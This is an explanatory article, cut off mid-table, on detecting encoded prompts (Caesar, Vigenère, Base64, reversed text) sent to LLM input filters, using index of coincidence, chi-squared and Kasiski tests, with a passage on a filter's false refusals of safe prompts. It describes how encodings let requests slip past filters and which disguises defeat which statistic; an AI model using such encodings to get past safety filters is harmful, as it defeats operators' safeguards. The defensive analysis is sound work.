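# Can the index of coincidence and the Kasiski examination detect encoded prompts?

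## Encoded prompts, input filters and the Vigenère cipher

An encoded prompt is an input to a language model written wholly or partly in a cipher or an encoding such as Base64. Many are innocent, including puzzles, cryptography homework and film spoilers. Others disguise a request that the model's operator would want to stop. Long before language models existed, cryptanalysts (people who break ciphers) studied enciphered text by counting its letters, and introductory courses still teach two of their tools. The index of coincidence measures how unevenly a text uses the alphabet. The Kasiski examination looks for repeated groups of letters and measures the distances between them. Running both on a prompt takes very little computation. It is unclear whether they would detect encoded prompts, and how much ordinary text they would flag as well.

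An input filter is a program or small model that screens a prompt before the main model answers it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter used in a typical arrangement, where the filter returns a safe or unsafe verdict with scores for categories of harm, and the application decides how to respond. Filters reach their verdicts in different ways. *guardscope* (2026), a study of the controls around AI agents, mentions Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit developers use to program their own sequence of checks.

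Developers seldom rely on the filter alone. They also train the main model to refuse, and some screen its answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this approach defence-in-depth, meaning the use of several independent safeguards so that if one fails, the others remain. Encoded prompts threaten the filter because the main model may be able to read a text that the filter cannot, and so answer a request that the filter did not recognise. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) suggest in *Broken-Token* that this gap may arise because the two learned from different data. Filter developers know about the problem, and *HaloGuard 1.0* lists encodings among the disguises within its scope.

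### Shifts, keywords and encodings

The Caesar shift moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, and write $m_i$ for a letter of the message and $j$ for the shift. The matching letter of the ciphertext, as the enciphered text is known, is then

$$c_i = (m_i + j) \bmod 26$$

where "mod 26" makes the count wrap round from Z to A. Subtracting $j$ instead of adding it deciphers the text. The shift is the cipher's key, the secret on which the transformation depends, as Silde (2026), in *Classical Encryption Techniques*, explains. ROT13, which internet users have long used to hide punchlines and spoilers, is the shift of 13.

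The Vigenère cipher applies a repeating sequence of Caesar shifts, and a keyword supplies the sequence. Let the keyword have $d$ letters with the numbers $k_0, \dots, k_{d-1}$, and count the letters of the message from zero. Then

$$c_i = (m_i + k_{i \bmod d}) \bmod 26$$

The keyword starts again after $d$ letters, so $d$ is the cipher's period, or a multiple of it if the keyword itself repeats a shorter string, as PAPA does.

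Michigan Technological University illustrates its cipher tutorials with a remark by the computer scientist Tony Hoare that begins "There are two ways". Here are those four words without their spaces, first under a Caesar shift of 3 and then under the Vigenère keyword SYSTEM:

```
plaintext         T H E R E A R E T W O W A Y S
Caesar, shift 3   W K H U H D U H W Z R Z D B V

keyword           S Y S T E M S Y S T E M S Y S
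Vigenère          L F W K I M J C L P S I S W K
```

For the first Vigenère letter, T is 19 and S is 18. They add up to 37, which wraps round to 11, or L. Caesar turns all three Es in the plaintext into H, while Vigenère turns them into W, I and C because a different letter of the keyword stands over each. Vigenère can also turn different plaintext letters into the same letter, as with the two Ws in the bottom row, which stand for E and Y.

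A monoalphabetic cipher always replaces a given letter with the same substitute. The Caesar cipher is the simplest case, but any rearrangement of the alphabet can serve as a key. Silde counts 26! such keys, more than $10^{26}$, compared with 25 useful Caesar shifts. In a polyalphabetic cipher, the substitute also depends on the letter's position. METU's *Data Protection and Security* classifies Vigenère as polyalphabetic, although with a one-letter keyword it is the same as a Caesar cipher.

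The distinction matters when counting letters. A monoalphabetic cipher only relabels the counts, so H appears in the Caesar line exactly as often as E does in the plaintext. A polyalphabetic cipher spreads each letter over several substitutes, which evens out the counts. Not every polyalphabetic cipher has a usable period, though. Silde cites the autokey cipher, which starts with a keyword and then uses the message as the rest of the key, so the key does not repeat.

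Base64 is an encoding and belongs to neither family. It is a fixed public rule for writing any computer data with 64 printable characters, and programmers often use it to carry images and attachments inside text. The rule cuts the data into groups of six bits and writes one character for each group. "There are two ways" always becomes VGhlcmUgYXJlIHR3byB3YXlz, because there is no key to vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines encryption as conversion into a format that only parties with the correct key can read, so Base64 is not encryption by that definition.

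The designer of a filter can't assume that the main model needs the key to decipher a prompt. A six-letter keyword allows $26^6$ possibilities, about 309 million, but breaking the cipher doesn't require trying them all. In the first lecture of the University of Ottawa's cryptography course *CSI 4108 / SEC 5101* (2026), the lecturer describes giving Microsoft's Copilot two ciphertexts without their keys. Copilot recovered a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* from the one enciphered with a scrambled alphabet. For the other, a Vigenère text, it found that the key had four letters, then solved the four Caesar shifts separately.

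It is less clear how often people send Vigenère text to chatbots, and recent work on detection concentrates on simpler disguises. Zychlinski and Kainan encoded roughly 20,000 English prompts in five ways: a Caesar shift of 3, Base64, binary digits, reversed text and leetspeak, which swaps letters for digits or symbols that look like them. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a filter with a deciphering step for Base64, Caesar shifts and translation into Zulu. Neither study offers measurements for Vigenère, the cipher the classical tests were invented to attack.

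Those inventors worked over about 75 years. Giovan Battista Bellaso had described the cipher in 1553, but later writers mistakenly credited it to Blaise de Vigenère, and for three centuries it had a reputation as unbreakable. Charles Babbage seems to have been the first to find a general solution. Michigan Technological University dates his use of the method to as early as 1846, while Simon Singh's *The Black Chamber* gives 1854. He did not publish it. Franksen (1993), in *Babbage and cryptography. Or, the mystery of Admiral Beaufort's cipher*, credits Babbage with discovering the periodicity of the key, and mentions a book on deciphering that he planned but never wrote. The credit went instead to Friedrich Kasiski, a German major, who published *Die Geheimschriften und die Dechiffrir-Kunst* in 1863. Western Connecticut State University's *Nineteenth Century Revelations* reprints parts of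 it in English, including his instructions for finding the length of the key from repeated groups of letters. The American cryptologist William Friedman added the index of coincidence in a paper he wrote in 1920. It appeared in 1922, and according to History of Information it was printed anonymously in Paris, with a French translation falsely dated 1921. The historian David Kahn, whom Michigan Technological University quotes, called it "the most important single publication in cryptography".

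### Thresholds, hits and false alarms

A statistic becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold and flags every prompt whose score falls on the wrong side of it. Zychlinski and Kainan, for instance, measure the average length of the pieces, or tokens, into which a model's tokenizer cuts a prompt. With the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they flag the prompt if that average is below 2.92 characters. Two rates describe how well any such detector does:

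$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{encoded prompts that it flags}}{\text{all encoded prompts}}$$

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{ordinary prompts that it flags}}{\text{all ordinary prompts}}$$

Moving the threshold to flag more prompts can raise either rate but never lower it. The hit rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a detector, since one that flags everything scores 100%. Yang and colleagues make the same point about filters in general, and they report a combined score adapted from the G-mean. The standard G-mean is the square root of the hit rate multiplied by the share of ordinary prompts that the filter lets through, so a filter that flags everything scores zero.

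*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports both hits and false alarms for a filter that scores harmfulness rather than encoding. Without the filter, the main model answered 349 of the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench collection. The filter blocked 517 of them at the input, a hit rate of 99.4%. On XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with similarly worded safe ones, the filter blocked 181 of 200 unsafe prompts (90.5%) and 24 safe ones. The published XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so if the study ran them all, the false alarm rate was 9.6%. The main model itself refused only three more safe prompts, so the filter caused most of the needless refusals.

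So the same filter looks nearly perfect on one set of prompts and noticeably worse on another. Hit rates and false alarm rates depend on the test prompts as well as the detector, and a figure from clean English prose may not hold for real traffic. Operators also need the base rate, the share of all prompts that are encoded. If it is very low, even a small false alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones.

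### The case for the classical tests

The proposal to put the index of coincidence and the Kasiski examination in front of a filter rests on three premises:

1. Encoding leaves a measurable statistical trace.
2. Ordinary inputs do not leave the same trace.
3. Acting on the trace improves moderation.

If all three hold, an operator has good reason to run the tests. Any one could fail even if the other two hold, and the later sections examine each in turn.

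The first premise needs checking for each cipher and each statistic, because a given statistic may not detect text that looks strange to a reader. The Caesar line above has the same pattern of repeated letters as the English it came from, so a measure of how uneven the letter counts are can't separate the two on its own. Reversed text is even harder to detect by counting letters, because it has the same letters in a different order. The premise also needs checking at different lengths, since fifteen letters are too few for any count to be reliable.

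The new use differs most from the old one on the second premise. Kasiski wrote for readers who already had a ciphertext and wanted its key, so they didn't have to worry about false alarms. An input filter must first determine whether a text is enciphered at all, and must do so for everything people paste into a chat window, including Finnish, source code, product numbers and tables of measurements. The original design of the tests does not guarantee that they can distinguish such text from ciphertext.

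As for the third, a flag indicates a prompt's form, not the intention behind it. The Ottawa lecturer's encoded prompt to Copilot contained text by Jane Austen, and a filter that blocked it would have made moderation worse. An operator could instead, for example, decipher the text and screen the result, or send the prompt to a slower, more capable filter. The value of a flag depends heavily on which response follows, and also on what other checks are already running. A system has to tokenize each prompt before the main model can process it, so the measure that Zychlinski and Kainan propose, which is based on token lengths, adds almost no computation. A letter count that works well could still be redundant if that measure catches the same prompts.

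## The index of coincidence and what it can see

The index of coincidence is the probability that two letters picked at random from a text are the same. It rises as a few letters make up more of the text.

Computing it takes only a count of each letter. Let the text have $N$ letters, and let $n_i$ be the number of times letter $i$ occurs, from $n_0$ for A to $n_{25}$ for Z. There are $N$ choices for the first letter and $N-1$ for the second, which makes $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs. In $n_i(n_i-1)$ of them, both letters are letter $i$. The index is therefore

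$$I = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{25} n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

In the 15 letters of "There are two ways", E occurs three times, T, R, A and W twice each, and H, O, Y and S once each. E gives 3 × 2 = 6 matching pairs, each doubled letter gives two, and the single letters give none. That makes 14 matches out of 15 × 14 = 210 pairs, or 0.067. The Vigenère version under the keyword SYSTEM has five letters that occur twice and five that occur once, so its index is 10/210, or 0.048. The index falls, as expected, but one more doubled letter would raise either figure by almost 0.01.

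### Why English comes out near 0.067

Suppose a language uses letter $i$ with probability $p_i$, and suppose for now that each letter is independent of the others. Two given positions both hold letter $i$ with probability $p_i \times p_i$. Adding this up over the alphabet gives the probability that the two positions match at all, and it is the same for every pair of positions. The expected number of matching pairs is then $N(N-1)\sum p_i^2$, and dividing by $N(N-1)$ leaves

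$$E[I] = \sum_{i=0}^{25} p_i^2$$

The length has cancelled out. Short texts have the same expected index as long ones, though they scatter more widely around it.

The "minus one" in $n_i(n_i-1)$ is easy to drop by mistake. Summing the squares of the observed frequencies $n_i/N$ omits it and so pairs every letter with itself. The U.S. Navy's *The Index of Coincidence*, a declassified training pamphlet, points out that this shortcut always gives too high a value. For 100 letters drawn uniformly at random, it gives 0.048 on average instead of 0.0385. A filter using the shortcut would mistake these random letters for English enciphered with a three-letter Vigenère keyword.

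For English, *Some Statistical Properties of Languages* (Pommerening, 1999) calculates the sum letter by letter and gets 0.0653. E, at 12.6% of the text, contributes about a quarter of that, and E, T, A, O and I together contribute over 60%, while the rare letters add very little. Other frequency tables give slightly different totals: 0.0656 in *Cryptanalysis of the Vigenère Cipher* (Christensen, 2015) and 0.0669 for the Navy. *The Friedman and Kasiski Tests* (University of Regina, 2006) prints the letter counts of an English sample and gives its index as 0.0656, but the printed counts give 0.0671. The usual round figure is 0.067, or 0.0667 to four places.

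Letters in real text are not independent. Pommerening cut a novel into 2,000 pieces of 100 letters and found an average index of 0.0639. For pieces of 26 letters, it was 0.0606. He suspects that neighbouring letters match less often than distant ones because doubled letters such as EE and OO are relatively rare. In a long text, few of the pairs are neighbours, so the effect fades.

If all 26 letters are equally likely, the sum is $26 \times (1/26)^2 = 1/26$, or about 0.0385. No other set of probabilities gives a lower value, because

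$$\sum p_i^2 = \frac{1}{26} + \sum \left(p_i - \frac{1}{26}\right)^2$$

and the second term can't be negative. That term is the squared distance between the letter frequencies and a perfectly even alphabet, and it is all that the index measures. For English it is 0.0667 − 0.0385 = 0.0282. The index of an actual text can still fall below 1/26, since 1/26 is only an average for random letters. A text with exactly 100 of each letter has an index of 0.0381, and one that never repeats a letter has an index of zero.

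### Two scales, and the size of the alphabet

Many sources multiply the index by 26, so that evenly distributed letters have an expected value of 1.00 and English about 1.73. The Navy pamphlet uses this normalised form, which it defines as the number of matches found divided by the number expected by chance, and rounds English to 1.75. Both forms go by the same name. A filter that flags every prompt with a normalised index below 1.3 would flag everything if its programmer forgot to multiply by 26, because the unnormalised index never exceeds 1.

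The name can also refer to the share of positions at which two different texts, written one above the other, have the same letter. Book of Gehn's *Index of Coincidence Explained* (2019), a blog post that starts from this version, criticizes the modern literature for confusing and misleading concepts. The two versions are closely related, though. Pommerening proves that if you slide a copy of a text along the original, wrapping it round at the end, the average share of matches over all shifts except zero is exactly the index of the single text.

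The factor of 26 applies only to a 26-letter alphabet. With $c$ equally likely symbols, the reference value is $1/c$. In *A Matrix-Based Polyalphabetic Algorithm for Information Encoding and Decoding Using Number Sequences*, Karagöz and Özgür (2026) designed a cipher that writes letters as numbers and measured an index of 0.0153 on a passage of 576 symbols. The output contained 158 different symbols, so, as they note, the proper reference is 1/158, or 0.0063. Normalised with that reference, the index is about 2.4, higher than the value for English. Using the 26-letter reference of 0.0385 would wrongly make the ciphertext look more uniform than random text.

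Prompts contain capitals, digits and punctuation, so a filter's designer has to make the same choice of alphabet before counting anything. The Base64 string VGhlcmUgYXJlIHR3byB3YXlz has an index of 0.022 if the filter counts all 24 characters and treats capitals and small letters as different, and the reference value is 1/64, or 0.016. If the filter drops the digits and ignores case, the same string has an index of 0.043 and the reference value is 0.0385. Either treatment is valid, but the designer has to choose a separate threshold for each.

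### Ciphers that leave the index unchanged

The formula uses the 26 counts and nothing else, and it treats them all alike. Two facts follow.

Relabelling the letters doesn't change the index. If a cipher always replaces letter $i$ with letter $\sigma(i)$, and no two letters share a substitute, then the ciphertext contains $\sigma(i)$ exactly $n_i$ times, so the sum has the same 26 terms in a different order.

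Reordering the letters doesn't change it either, since moving a letter to another place leaves every $n_i$ as it was.

So the index is exactly the same for an English text and for any simple substitution of it, including a Caesar shift such as ROT13 or a reversed alphabet in which A becomes Z. Writing the text backwards or shuffling it in any other way doesn't change the index either, even in combination with a substitution. More text doesn't help, because there is no difference to measure. Suppose an operator tests the index as a detector on a set of ordinary prompts and on Caesar-shifted copies of them. Whatever the threshold, it flags an encoded prompt if and only if it flags the original, so the hit rate equals the false alarm rate. Two of the five encodings that Zychlinski and Kainan tested, the Caesar shift and reversed text, fall into this group.

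Cryptanalysts saw the invariance as an advantage because it helped them identify the kind of cipher they faced. Christensen gives the usual rule that an index near 0.065 suggests a monoalphabetic cipher and one near 0.038 a polyalphabetic one. His two examples have indices of 0.0701 and 0.0441. The Navy pamphlet concludes that an intercepted message with a normalised index of 1.79 must be a simple substitution, a rearrangement of the plaintext, or both. In an input filter, such an index could also mean that the message is ordinary writing, as most prompts will be.

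The pamphlet then separates its three explanations by counting pairs of neighbouring letters instead of single letters. The normalised index for pairs is about 4.75 in English. Thorough shuffling breaks up common pairs such as TH and lowers the index to about 3, the square of the single-letter value. This would help a filter detect shuffled text, but not text disguised by simple substitution or written backwards. Both methods only relabel the pairs, as when reversal turns every TH into HT, so the index for pairs stays the same.

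### Why a Vigenère key lowers it

Under a Vigenère key, the frequency peaks of one shifted alphabet fall into the troughs of another, which lowers the index. If the ciphertext is written in rows of $d$ letters, where $d$ is the period, every letter in a column has undergone the same shift. Christensen uses this arrangement to work out how far the index falls, comparing how likely two randomly chosen letters are to match when they come from the same column and when they come from different columns.

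Choose the first letter. Its column has about $N/d$ letters, so of the $N-1$ letters left to choose from, $N/d - 1$ are in the same column. The probability that the second letter comes from there is

$$s = \frac{N/d - 1}{N - 1}$$

Two letters from the same column match whenever their plaintext letters match, which for English has probability 0.0667. Two letters from different columns have usually undergone different shifts. For any particular pair of shifts the probability of a match may be higher or lower, but averaged over all 26 possible differences between two shifts it is exactly 1/26. Putting the two cases together gives

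$$E[I] \approx 0.0667\,s + 0.0385\,(1-s) = 0.0385 + 0.0282 \times \frac{N/d - 1}{N - 1}$$

The University of Regina gets an equivalent formula by counting the pairs within columns and between them. For 100 letters of English, the values are:

| Period $d$ | Pairs from the same column | Expected index | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Caesar shift) | 100% | 0.0667 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 49.5% | 0.0525 | 1.36 |
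| 5 | 19.2% | 0.0439 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.0411 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 4.0% | 0.0396 | 1.03 |

Most of the fall occurs with short keywords. A two-letter keyword removes half of the excess over 0.0385, and a five-letter keyword removes about four fifths. A longer text doesn't change these averages much, because $s$ approaches $1/d$ as $N$ grows. For a period of 10, the expected index of a very long text is 0.0413.

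Pommerening's worked examples agree with the formula. He measured 0.0440 on a German ciphertext of just over 1,100 letters with a period of 7, and the German version of the formula predicts 0.0439. A second ciphertext, in English, had only 148 letters and turned out to have a period of 20. Its index was 0.0386, the same as for random letters.

It is tempting to run the formula backwards and estimate the period from the index. For a long text this gives

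$$d \approx \frac{0.0282}{I - 0.0385}$$

With German constants, Pommerening estimates a period of 6.85 for the text whose period was 7. But the formula's denominator shrinks as the period grows, so small errors in the index then have large effects on the estimate. An index of 0.0411 gives a period of about 11, while 0.0401 gives about 18. The cryptanalyst Abraham Sinkov, after whom Pommerening names the formula, used it only to tell monoalphabetic ciphers from polyalphabetic ones. He found the period by measuring the columns separately.

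### Repeated key letters and partly encoded prompts

The formula assumes that different columns have unrelated shifts. When a keyword repeats a letter, two of its columns have the same shift, and their letters match as often as letters from a single column would. What matters is the probability that two positions share a shift. In a long text with $d$ different key letters, that probability is $1/d$. If key letter $k$ occurs $m_k$ times in the keyword, it becomes

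$$\sum_k \left(\frac{m_k}{d}\right)^2$$

SYSTEM has two Ss and four other letters, so the sum is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/36, or 0.22, compared with 0.17 for six different letters. This raises the expected index by less than 0.002. BANANA has three As, two Ns and a B, so the sum is 14/36, or 0.39. Its expected index is about 0.049, compared with about 0.043 for six different letters, so it could be mistaken for a keyword of two or three letters.

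The squares come from a general rule in the Navy pamphlet. When a text consists of several parts whose letter frequencies are unrelated, each part contributes its excess over the random value, multiplied by the square of its share of the whole. The rule also covers partly encoded prompts, such as an instruction in plain English followed by a block of ciphertext. Suppose the block is enciphered with a long Vigenère key, so that its letter frequencies are almost even. If it makes up half of the prompt, the English contributes a quarter of its usual excess and the index of the whole is about 0.046. If it makes up a fifth, the English contributes 64% and the index is about 0.057, much closer to that of ordinary English. A filter that measures each paragraph separately would avoid this dilution.

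A Caesar shift has the opposite effect. The shifted block and the English around it each have a normal index, but together they have a lower one. Using Pommerening's letter frequencies, a text that is half plain English and half English shifted by 3 has an index of about 0.050, or about 0.054 with ROT13. Since letter order doesn't affect the index, the mixture is equivalent to a Vigenère text with a two-letter keyword. The index is therefore invariant only if one substitution covers everything the filter counts, and a filter that measured the plain and shifted parts separately would find nothing unusual.

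### Reading a low value

In *The Index of Coincidence and Its Applications in Cryptanalysis* (reprinted in 1987), Friedman finds the period of a cipher machine by comparing several readings of the index, without guessing any plaintext. E. J. Vogel, a chief clerk, had devised the machine, which used five rotating disks, and submitted 26 test messages. Friedman knew how the machine worked and that its period had to be a multiple of five. He wrote the longest message, 539 letters, in rows of 100, 105, and so on up to 125, and counted the matching pairs within the columns at each width. Rows of 115 gave 60 matches out of a possible 1,006, or 0.060, while the other widths gave between 0.033 and 0.044. A footnote he added later gives the expected values as 0.066 for a correct guess of the width and 0.038 for a wrong one.

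He then used the same count to line up the messages. When he slid two of them along the longest one, the right position produced 86 matches and no other position produced more than 64. In both steps he compared several arrangements of text that he knew to be enciphered, and he only needed one to stand out.

An input filter that computes the index of a whole prompt gets a single number, which it has to compare with the indices of other people's prompts. If a long prompt has an index of 0.041, its letters are unusually evenly distributed. Encipherment with a ten-letter Vigenère keyword would explain that, but so would an unenciphered list of randomly generated licence keys. The formula for $E[I]$ predicts the index of a prompt already known to be Vigenère text, but it can't be used to work out how often ordinary prompts score that low.

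## Recognising a shifted alphabet by its letter counts

ROT13 turns every T into a G, so an English text enciphered this way has far too many Gs. The index of coincidence misses this because it ignores which letter each count belongs to. Comparing each letter's count with its expected frequency in English reveals the shift.

### The chi-squared statistic

Let $n_i$ be the count of letter $i$ in a text of $N$ letters, and $p_i$ its usual frequency in English. English text of that length should contain about $Np_i$ of the letter. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

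$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=0}^{25} \frac{(n_i - Np_i)^2}{Np_i}$$

A low value means a close match. If the letters were independent draws with English frequencies, letter $i$ would contribute $1-p_i$ on average, so the sum would average 25 at any length. For text with other frequencies, the sum grows roughly in proportion to the text length $N$. Some teaching pages, including the University of Southampton's *Chi-squared test*, divide the sum by $N$, so a threshold set for one version can't be used for the other.

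Now replace the English frequencies with an even alphabet, so that every $p_i$ is 1/26. The sum of the squared counts is $N(N-1)I + N$, where $I$ is the index of coincidence, and the formula becomes

$$\chi^2_{\text{even}} = \frac{26}{N}\sum n_i^2 - N = 25 + (N-1)(26I - 1)$$

For a given text length, chi-squared measured against uniform letter frequencies is a linear function of the index of coincidence. The University of Mainz's *KULLBACK's Cross-Product Sum Statistic* proves the same kind of relation between the index and the sum of squared frequencies. Chi-squared becomes sensitive to a shift when English frequencies are used as the reference.

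### Trying all 26 shifts

The search for a Caesar shift has four steps:

1. Keep only the letters, ignore case, and count them.
2. For each shift $k$ from 0 to 25, compare the count of letter $i+k$ (wrapping round after Z) with the English frequency of letter $i$, and compute chi-squared.
3. Note the score at shift 0 and the lowest score among the other 25.
4. Flag the text if that lowest score is good enough for English and the score at shift 0 is not.

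The filter counts the letters only once, because undoing a shift rotates the list of counts. Yang and colleagues' DecipherGuard also tries different shifts, but it uses a language detector instead of letter counts.

Here is a sentence of 42 letters under ROT13:

```
plaintext   THE TRAIN TO THE COAST LEAVES AT NINE IN THE MORNING
ROT13       GUR GENVA GB GUR PBNFG YRNIRF NG AVAR VA GUR ZBEAVAT
```

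Suppose, for illustration, that the filter counts a score below 50 as a good fit and one above 100 as a bad fit. The following table gives the scores for four of the shifts, using the English frequencies that Pommerening lists. The last column is for a simpler test described below.

| Shift undone | Chi-squared | Common letters, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 16 | 37 |
| 19 | 88 | 17 |
| 0 | 139 | 20 |
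| 14 | 537 | 22 |

The filter flags the sentence because its letter counts fit English when a shift of 13 is undone, but not at shift 0. No other shift scores below 88. Measured against an alphabet in which every letter is equally common, the sentence scores 72 whichever shift is undone.

The gap between the scores of the correct shift and the next best is wider in longer texts. Michigan Tech's *Vig Frequency Analysis* applies the search to 369 letters of Mark Antony's funeral speech from *Julius Caesar*, shifted by 19. The correct shift scores 0.085 per letter and the next best 2.72, or about 31 and 1,000 in total.

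Chi-squared is too sensitive to rare letters. In the ROT13 sentence, seven Gs, four Vs and a single Z supply 98 of the 139 points at shift 0. The Z alone supplies 22, because the expected number of Zs in 42 letters is only 0.042. A word such as "zoo" can inflate the score of unencoded English in the same way. This sensitivity also makes the choice of frequency table matter more than it should. Pommerening puts X at 1 letter in 1,000. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper from the Second World War, puts it at 16 in 1,000, as a compromise between ordinary language and telegraphese. One X in a text of 100 letters adds 8 points with Pommerening's figure and 0.2 with Turing's. Counting J, Q, X and Z as a single class reduces the problem.

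Even so, chi-squared performs well compared with other statistics. In *Statistical Techniques For Language Recognition*, Ganesan and Sherman (1994) compared five statistics, including the index of coincidence, on strings of 2 to 131,072 characters. None was best in every case. Chi-squared was the most powerful at distinguishing a known type of English from uniformly random characters. A likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the text is under two explanations, did better when they added random noise to the samples.

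### Friedman's most-frequent-letters test

William Friedman proposed a cruder score in 1918, which Pommerening describes and tests. It counts how many letters of a text are among the ten most common in English (E, T, O, A, N, I, R, S, H and D). These make up 73.9% of average English but only 10/26, or 38.5%, of random text. To search for a shift, an analyst undoes each possible shift in turn and picks the one that gives the highest count.

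In the train sentence, 37 of the 42 letters belong to the set once shift 13 is undone. The next best shift, 14, gives 22. A stray Z now lowers the score by one point out of 42, so the rare-letter problem disappears. However, the test does not distinguish between letters within either group, so a text made entirely of Ds would score as perfect English.

Pommerening tried the test on 2,000 ten-letter pieces of Rudyard Kipling's novel *Kim* and 2,000 pieces of random text. With a pass mark of five common letters, it wrongly rejected 65 of the English pieces and let through 645 of the random ones. For pieces of 20 letters and a pass mark of 11, he calculates that it would reject 1.9% of English and accept about 10% of random text.

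### Texts that defeat the shift search

No single shift can undo a scrambled alphabet. When the train sentence is written in a reversed alphabet, with A for Z and B for Y, the lowest of the 26 chi-squared scores is 96, so the filter does not flag it. The index of coincidence is still 0.082, the same as for the plaintext. A high index with a poor fit at every shift suggests a scrambled alphabet, though a foreign language can produce the same combination.

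The test makes the opposite error on text written backwards. Reversing a sentence doesn't change its letter counts, so the train sentence in reverse still scores 16 at shift 0 and passes as ordinary writing.

The first sentence of Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a convenient test for other languages. The German version, "Alle Menschen sind frei und gleich an Würde und Rechten geboren", scores 24 at shift 0 with the accent removed. The English version scores 39, because the Q in "equal" alone adds 18. By this measure, the German sentence fits English letter frequencies better than the English one does, and neither score raises an alarm. The most-frequent-letters test can hardly separate the two languages either, since their ten most common letters are the same except that German has U where English has O.

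The same sentence in Polish, again without accents, scores 289 at shift 0, and its four Zs account for 238 of that. It fits best at shift 22, where it scores 87. A filter that only checked whether another shift fitted better than shift 0 would flag this ordinary Polish text. Also requiring the best score to be below 50 prevents the mistake here, so the filter needs both tests.

### Letter pairs

Detecting reversed text and scrambled alphabets requires statistics on neighbouring letters. TH is one of the most common pairs in English and HT is rare, so reversing a text changes its pair counts even though its letter counts stay the same. The pair version of the index of coincidence treats all pairs alike, so a useful score has to give each pair its own weight.

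Pommerening's score does so. If $k_{ij}$ is the number of times letter $j$ directly follows letter $i$ in the text, and $p_{ij}$ is the frequency of that pair in English, then

$$S = \sum_{i,j} k_{ij} \log_{10}(10000\,p_{ij})$$

with a weight of zero for any pair rarer than 1 in 10,000. A pair that makes up 3% of English adds about 2.5, and one that makes up 0.1% adds 1. On ten-letter pieces of *Kim*, with a pass mark of 11, this score wrongly rejected 86 of 2,000 and let through only 36 of 2,000 random pieces. The most-frequent-letters test had let through 645.

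To catch reversed text, a filter can score the prompt in both directions and flag it if the backward reading looks much more like English. The difference between the two scores will be smaller than that between English and random letters, because some letter pairs, such as ER and RE, are common in both directions. Pommerening did not test reversed text.

Scrambled alphabets are harder to detect because there are too many keys to try them all. A low pair score at every shift shows only that the text isn't shifted English, and Polish text would also score low. To distinguish the two, the filter has to search for the key. Lennert (2001), in *Heuristic Language Analysis*, wrote a program that starts from a random key, tries every swap of two letters, keeps the swap that raises a pair score most, and repeats until no swap raises it. The result was readable, with errors in uncommon characters,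 but the search took about twelve hours on a 650 MHz processor. If such a search turns an odd-looking text into good English, a scrambled alphabet is a much better explanation than Polish.

Single-letter counts still have one advantage over pair counts. They work on letters taken from a text at intervals, such as one column of a Vigenère ciphertext, because they don't depend on which letters were adjacent in the plaintext.

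### Allowing for the extra tries

Short texts with unusual letter counts can fit the wrong shift. UC Davis' *Breaking a Cæsar Cipher* uses the plaintext SOSOSEAMSTRESS, enciphered with a shift of 3, which has six Ss and only two Es in 14 letters. The page scores each shift by multiplying the share of each deciphered letter by its English frequency and adding up the products, so a higher score means a better fit. The correct shift scores 0.0762, but shift 17, which turns all the Ss into Es, scores 0.0763. Chi-squared does better here because shift 17 also produces two Qs, and it gives the correct shift 39 and shift 17 307. Even so, another wrong shift scores 51, just outside the limit of 50 used above.

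Taking the best of many scores makes a false match more likely. If each of 25 wrong shifts had an independent 1% chance of passing as English, the chance that at least one passes would be $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or 22%. The shifts are not independent, since they all rearrange the same counts, but the overall chance can't exceed 25 times the chance for a single shift. To keep the overall rate at or below 1%, a designer can set the limit so that each wrong shift passes at most 0.04% of the time.

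Raising the pass mark lets fewer wrong shifts through but rejects more genuine English. These estimates use Pommerening's figures for 20-letter texts and treat wrong shifts as random letters. With a pass mark of 11 common letters, each wrong shift has about a 10% chance of passing, so two or three of the 25 pass on average. With a mark of 14, the chance falls to about 0.4% per shift, and the chance that any of the 25 passes is at most 10%. But a quarter of genuine English texts then fail, compared with 2% at a mark of 11.

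Trying the other 25 shifts poses little risk of wrongly flagging prompts in plain English, since shift 0 already fits them. The risk is greater for text that fits English badly as it stands, such as part numbers or Polish, because each such prompt gets 25 chances to look like English by accident. Random letters only approximate those prompts, so a designer would have to set the final limit using real ones.

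When scoring one column of a Vigenère cipher, Turing corrects for the number of possible shifts by starting each of the 26 at odds of 1 to 25. For each deciphered letter, he then multiplies the odds by $26p_i$, the ratio of the letter's frequency in English to its frequency in random text. For one shift, nine letters multiplied the odds by about 140, which raised them to only about 5 to 1 in favour.

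Turing already knew that he had a Vigenère ciphertext. An input filter can't assume that a prompt is encoded, so its starting odds must include the base rate of shifted prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is Caesar-shifted, and all 25 shifts are equally common, each shift starts at about 1 in 250,000. Nine letters like Turing's would be far too little evidence to overcome those odds. The 42 letters of the train sentence multiply the odds by more than ten billion when the only alternative is random letters.

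A small error rate also matters more when a cipher has more keys. Kimball (1966), in *A Text Recognition Procedure for Cryptanalysis*, tested a letter-frequency score of this type on a cipher with 456,976 keys. The score recognised the correct plaintext about 80% of the time and accepted a wrong key with probability 0.00008. At that rate, trying every key would produce about 37 false solutions, while trying the 25 wrong shifts of a Caesar cipher would produce a false solution for about one text in 500.

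## Repeated groups and the period

No single shift undoes a Vigenère cipher, so trying all 26 shifts on the whole text fails. But anyone who knows the period can solve each column of the text as a Caesar cipher. Finding the period is harder. Cryptanalysts look for it in repeated groups of letters and in the letter counts of the columns.

### The Kasiski examination

The examination has three steps:

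1. Find every group of three or more letters that occurs more than once in the ciphertext.
2. Note the distance from the start of one occurrence to the start of the next.
3. Look for a number that divides most of the distances. It is probably the period, or a factor or multiple of it.

Michigan Technological University applies these steps to the whole of Tony Hoare's remark, 205 letters enciphered with the keyword SYSTEM. It lists these repeats, counting positions from zero:

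| Group | Positions | Distance | Plaintext |
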